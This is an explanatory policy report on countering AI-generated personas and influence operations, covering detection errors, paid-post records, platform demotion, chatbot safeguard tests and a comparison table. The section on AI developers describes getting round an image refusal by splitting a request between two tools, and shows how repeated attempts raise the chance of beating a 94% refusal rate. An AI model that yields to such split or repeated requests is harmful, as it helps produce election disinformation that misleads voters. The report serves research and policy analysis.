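Detection errors could harm many honest users. Suppose a million groups of accounts are each promoting a shared message, and 1,000 of the groups are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fake groups and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 900 fake groups and 9,990 real ones. Only about 8% of the flagged groups would be fake. A platform that deleted them all automatically would mostly silence real groups such as fan clubs, unions and charities, so people need to review the flagged groups before the platform acts.

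### Payment records and limits on reach

Large platforms already publish libraries of the advertisements they sell, but posts may not appear there if a brand pays the influencer directly. A public record of paid posts would list the account, the payer, the dates and perhaps the amount. It would help against hidden selling, and if one company had paid for 300 accounts that seemed to agree independently, it would also show that they had the same payer.

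Political advertising shows some of what such records can reveal. The Wesleyan Media Project found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in the 2026 midterm campaign, and sponsors had spent more than $137 million promoting them, Raw Story reported. About 70% had no AI disclaimer. Researchers could identify many of the advertisements only because they ran in one of the 30 states that require some disclosure, so the true total of AI advertisements is probably higher. Disclosure therefore helps researchers count them, even if it doesn't make voters harder to persuade.

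A payment record wouldn't cover operators who have no sponsor. Jessica Foster's operator sold subscriptions, and a company that invents its own influencer doesn't have to pay anyone to endorse its products. Small creators would also have more paperwork and less privacy about their income.

Platforms can also stop paying for unlabelled personas or stop recommending them. Ending recommendations would probably matter more, since most of the Canadian network's TikTok viewers didn't follow its accounts. Instagram couldn't withhold the money Foster earned on other sites, but it could have stopped showing the account to new people.

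Some platforms have started to use these powers. In January 2026, YouTube removed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views under a policy on inauthentic content, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. After Indicator published a story on AI-generated legal videos that February, it reported that YouTube had banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money. *How LinkedIn, Instagram, YouTube, and TikTok Are Downranking AI Slop*, a guide from the marketing software company SocialPilot, found that only LinkedIn, of the four, had confirmed reducing a post's reach because AI had made it.

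Since August 2026, Snapchat has refused to recommend wholly AI-generated videos on its Spotlight feed, according to Compare the Cloud. If that includes labelled videos, an operator who labels a video is certain to lose the recommended audience, while one who doesn't loses it only if Snapchat detects the video. In Wu and colleagues' model, a labelled post would then keep almost none of its value, so operators would do better to hide their use of AI at nearly any detection rate. A platform that wants operators to disclose should withhold recommendation only from unlabelled personas. That would also be fairer to artists and to people who use an avatar because they don't want to show their own face.

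### What AI developers can refuse

Companies that make AI tools can refuse to produce deceptive material, and recent tests of election safeguards show that they do so unevenly. The Brennan Center tested six popular chatbots between February and August 2026. All of them refused to endorse false claims about elections, even when pressed, Ahmed reports. But every tool the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced something convincing, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box or a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

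*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the researchers repeated the image tests in October, OpenAI was the only company behind the six generators that had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

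The same month, however, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results can be right, because the Brennan Center asked for evidence of election fraud and NewsGuard asked about candidates. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness the Brennan Center tested but left a similar one open. An earlier test, CCDH's *Fake Image Factories*, got election disinformation from image generators in 41% of cases. It used different prompts and tools, so the difference doesn't show that safeguards have got worse.

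An operator can also split a request between tools. When the Brennan Center asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway produced the scene with ordinary letters instead. The researchers then gave that image to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots when asked.

Tests of personas are rarer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which someone tries to build an influence operation, with tactics such as fake personas. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Those are good rates for a single attempt, but an operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 71%:

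1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.71

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and the company may close the account. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run a whole campaign without human prompting. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, but the latest models refused nearly all of them with safeguards in place. Even so, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

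Developers face a harder problem with personas than with forged ballots. A request for a picture of a smiling nurse in Buffalo is harmless in itself, and the developer can't know whether the person will label the account as synthetic. Refusing all such requests would also block legitimate ones from novelists, game designers and honest brands. But the developer can see what a customer does over weeks, and a customer who asks for seven invented journalists and almost 100 news stories, as the Iranian operatives did, is easier to recognise than one who asks for a single face. The developer can't see this activity when the operator runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

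Developers' tools can also help people resist false claims. The chatbots in the Brennan Center's study argued against election myths, although half of their responses contained an error or a bad citation, according to a passage of the study that Hendrix quoted. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written prebunking, which warns people about a false claim before they encounter it. Their experiment used articles and chatbot conversations, and began with 5,432 American voters just before the 2024 election. Sinclair told Caltech that scientists have long agreed that prebunking works, but that writing it used to take too much human effort. Prebunking can prepare people for a false claim whoever makes it, but they won't learn from it that a persona is invented.

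### Safeguards and harms compared

In the table, "tested" means someone has measured the safeguard's effect on that harm or a close equivalent, and the result is in brackets. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect the safeguard to help but no direct measurement. "Unsupported" means there is neither.

| Safeguard | Deceived about the speaker | Sold to unknowingly | Misled about facts | Misled about agreement |
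|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible AI label | Tested (most people believe it when they see it) | Unsupported | Tested (no clear effect on belief) | Unsupported |
| Provenance data | Tested (platforms often fail to show it) | Unsupported | Plausible for faked scenes | Unsupported |
| Proof that a human runs the account | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible |
| Publicly named operator | Plausible | Plausible | Unsupported | Plausible |
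| Network detection | Plausible | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible |
| Public record of paid posts | Unsupported | Plausible | Unsupported | Plausible |
| No payment or recommendation without a label | Plausible | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible |
| Restrictions by AI developers | Tested (90–94% in one company's own simulations) | Unsupported | Tested (strong for text, weak for images) | Plausible |
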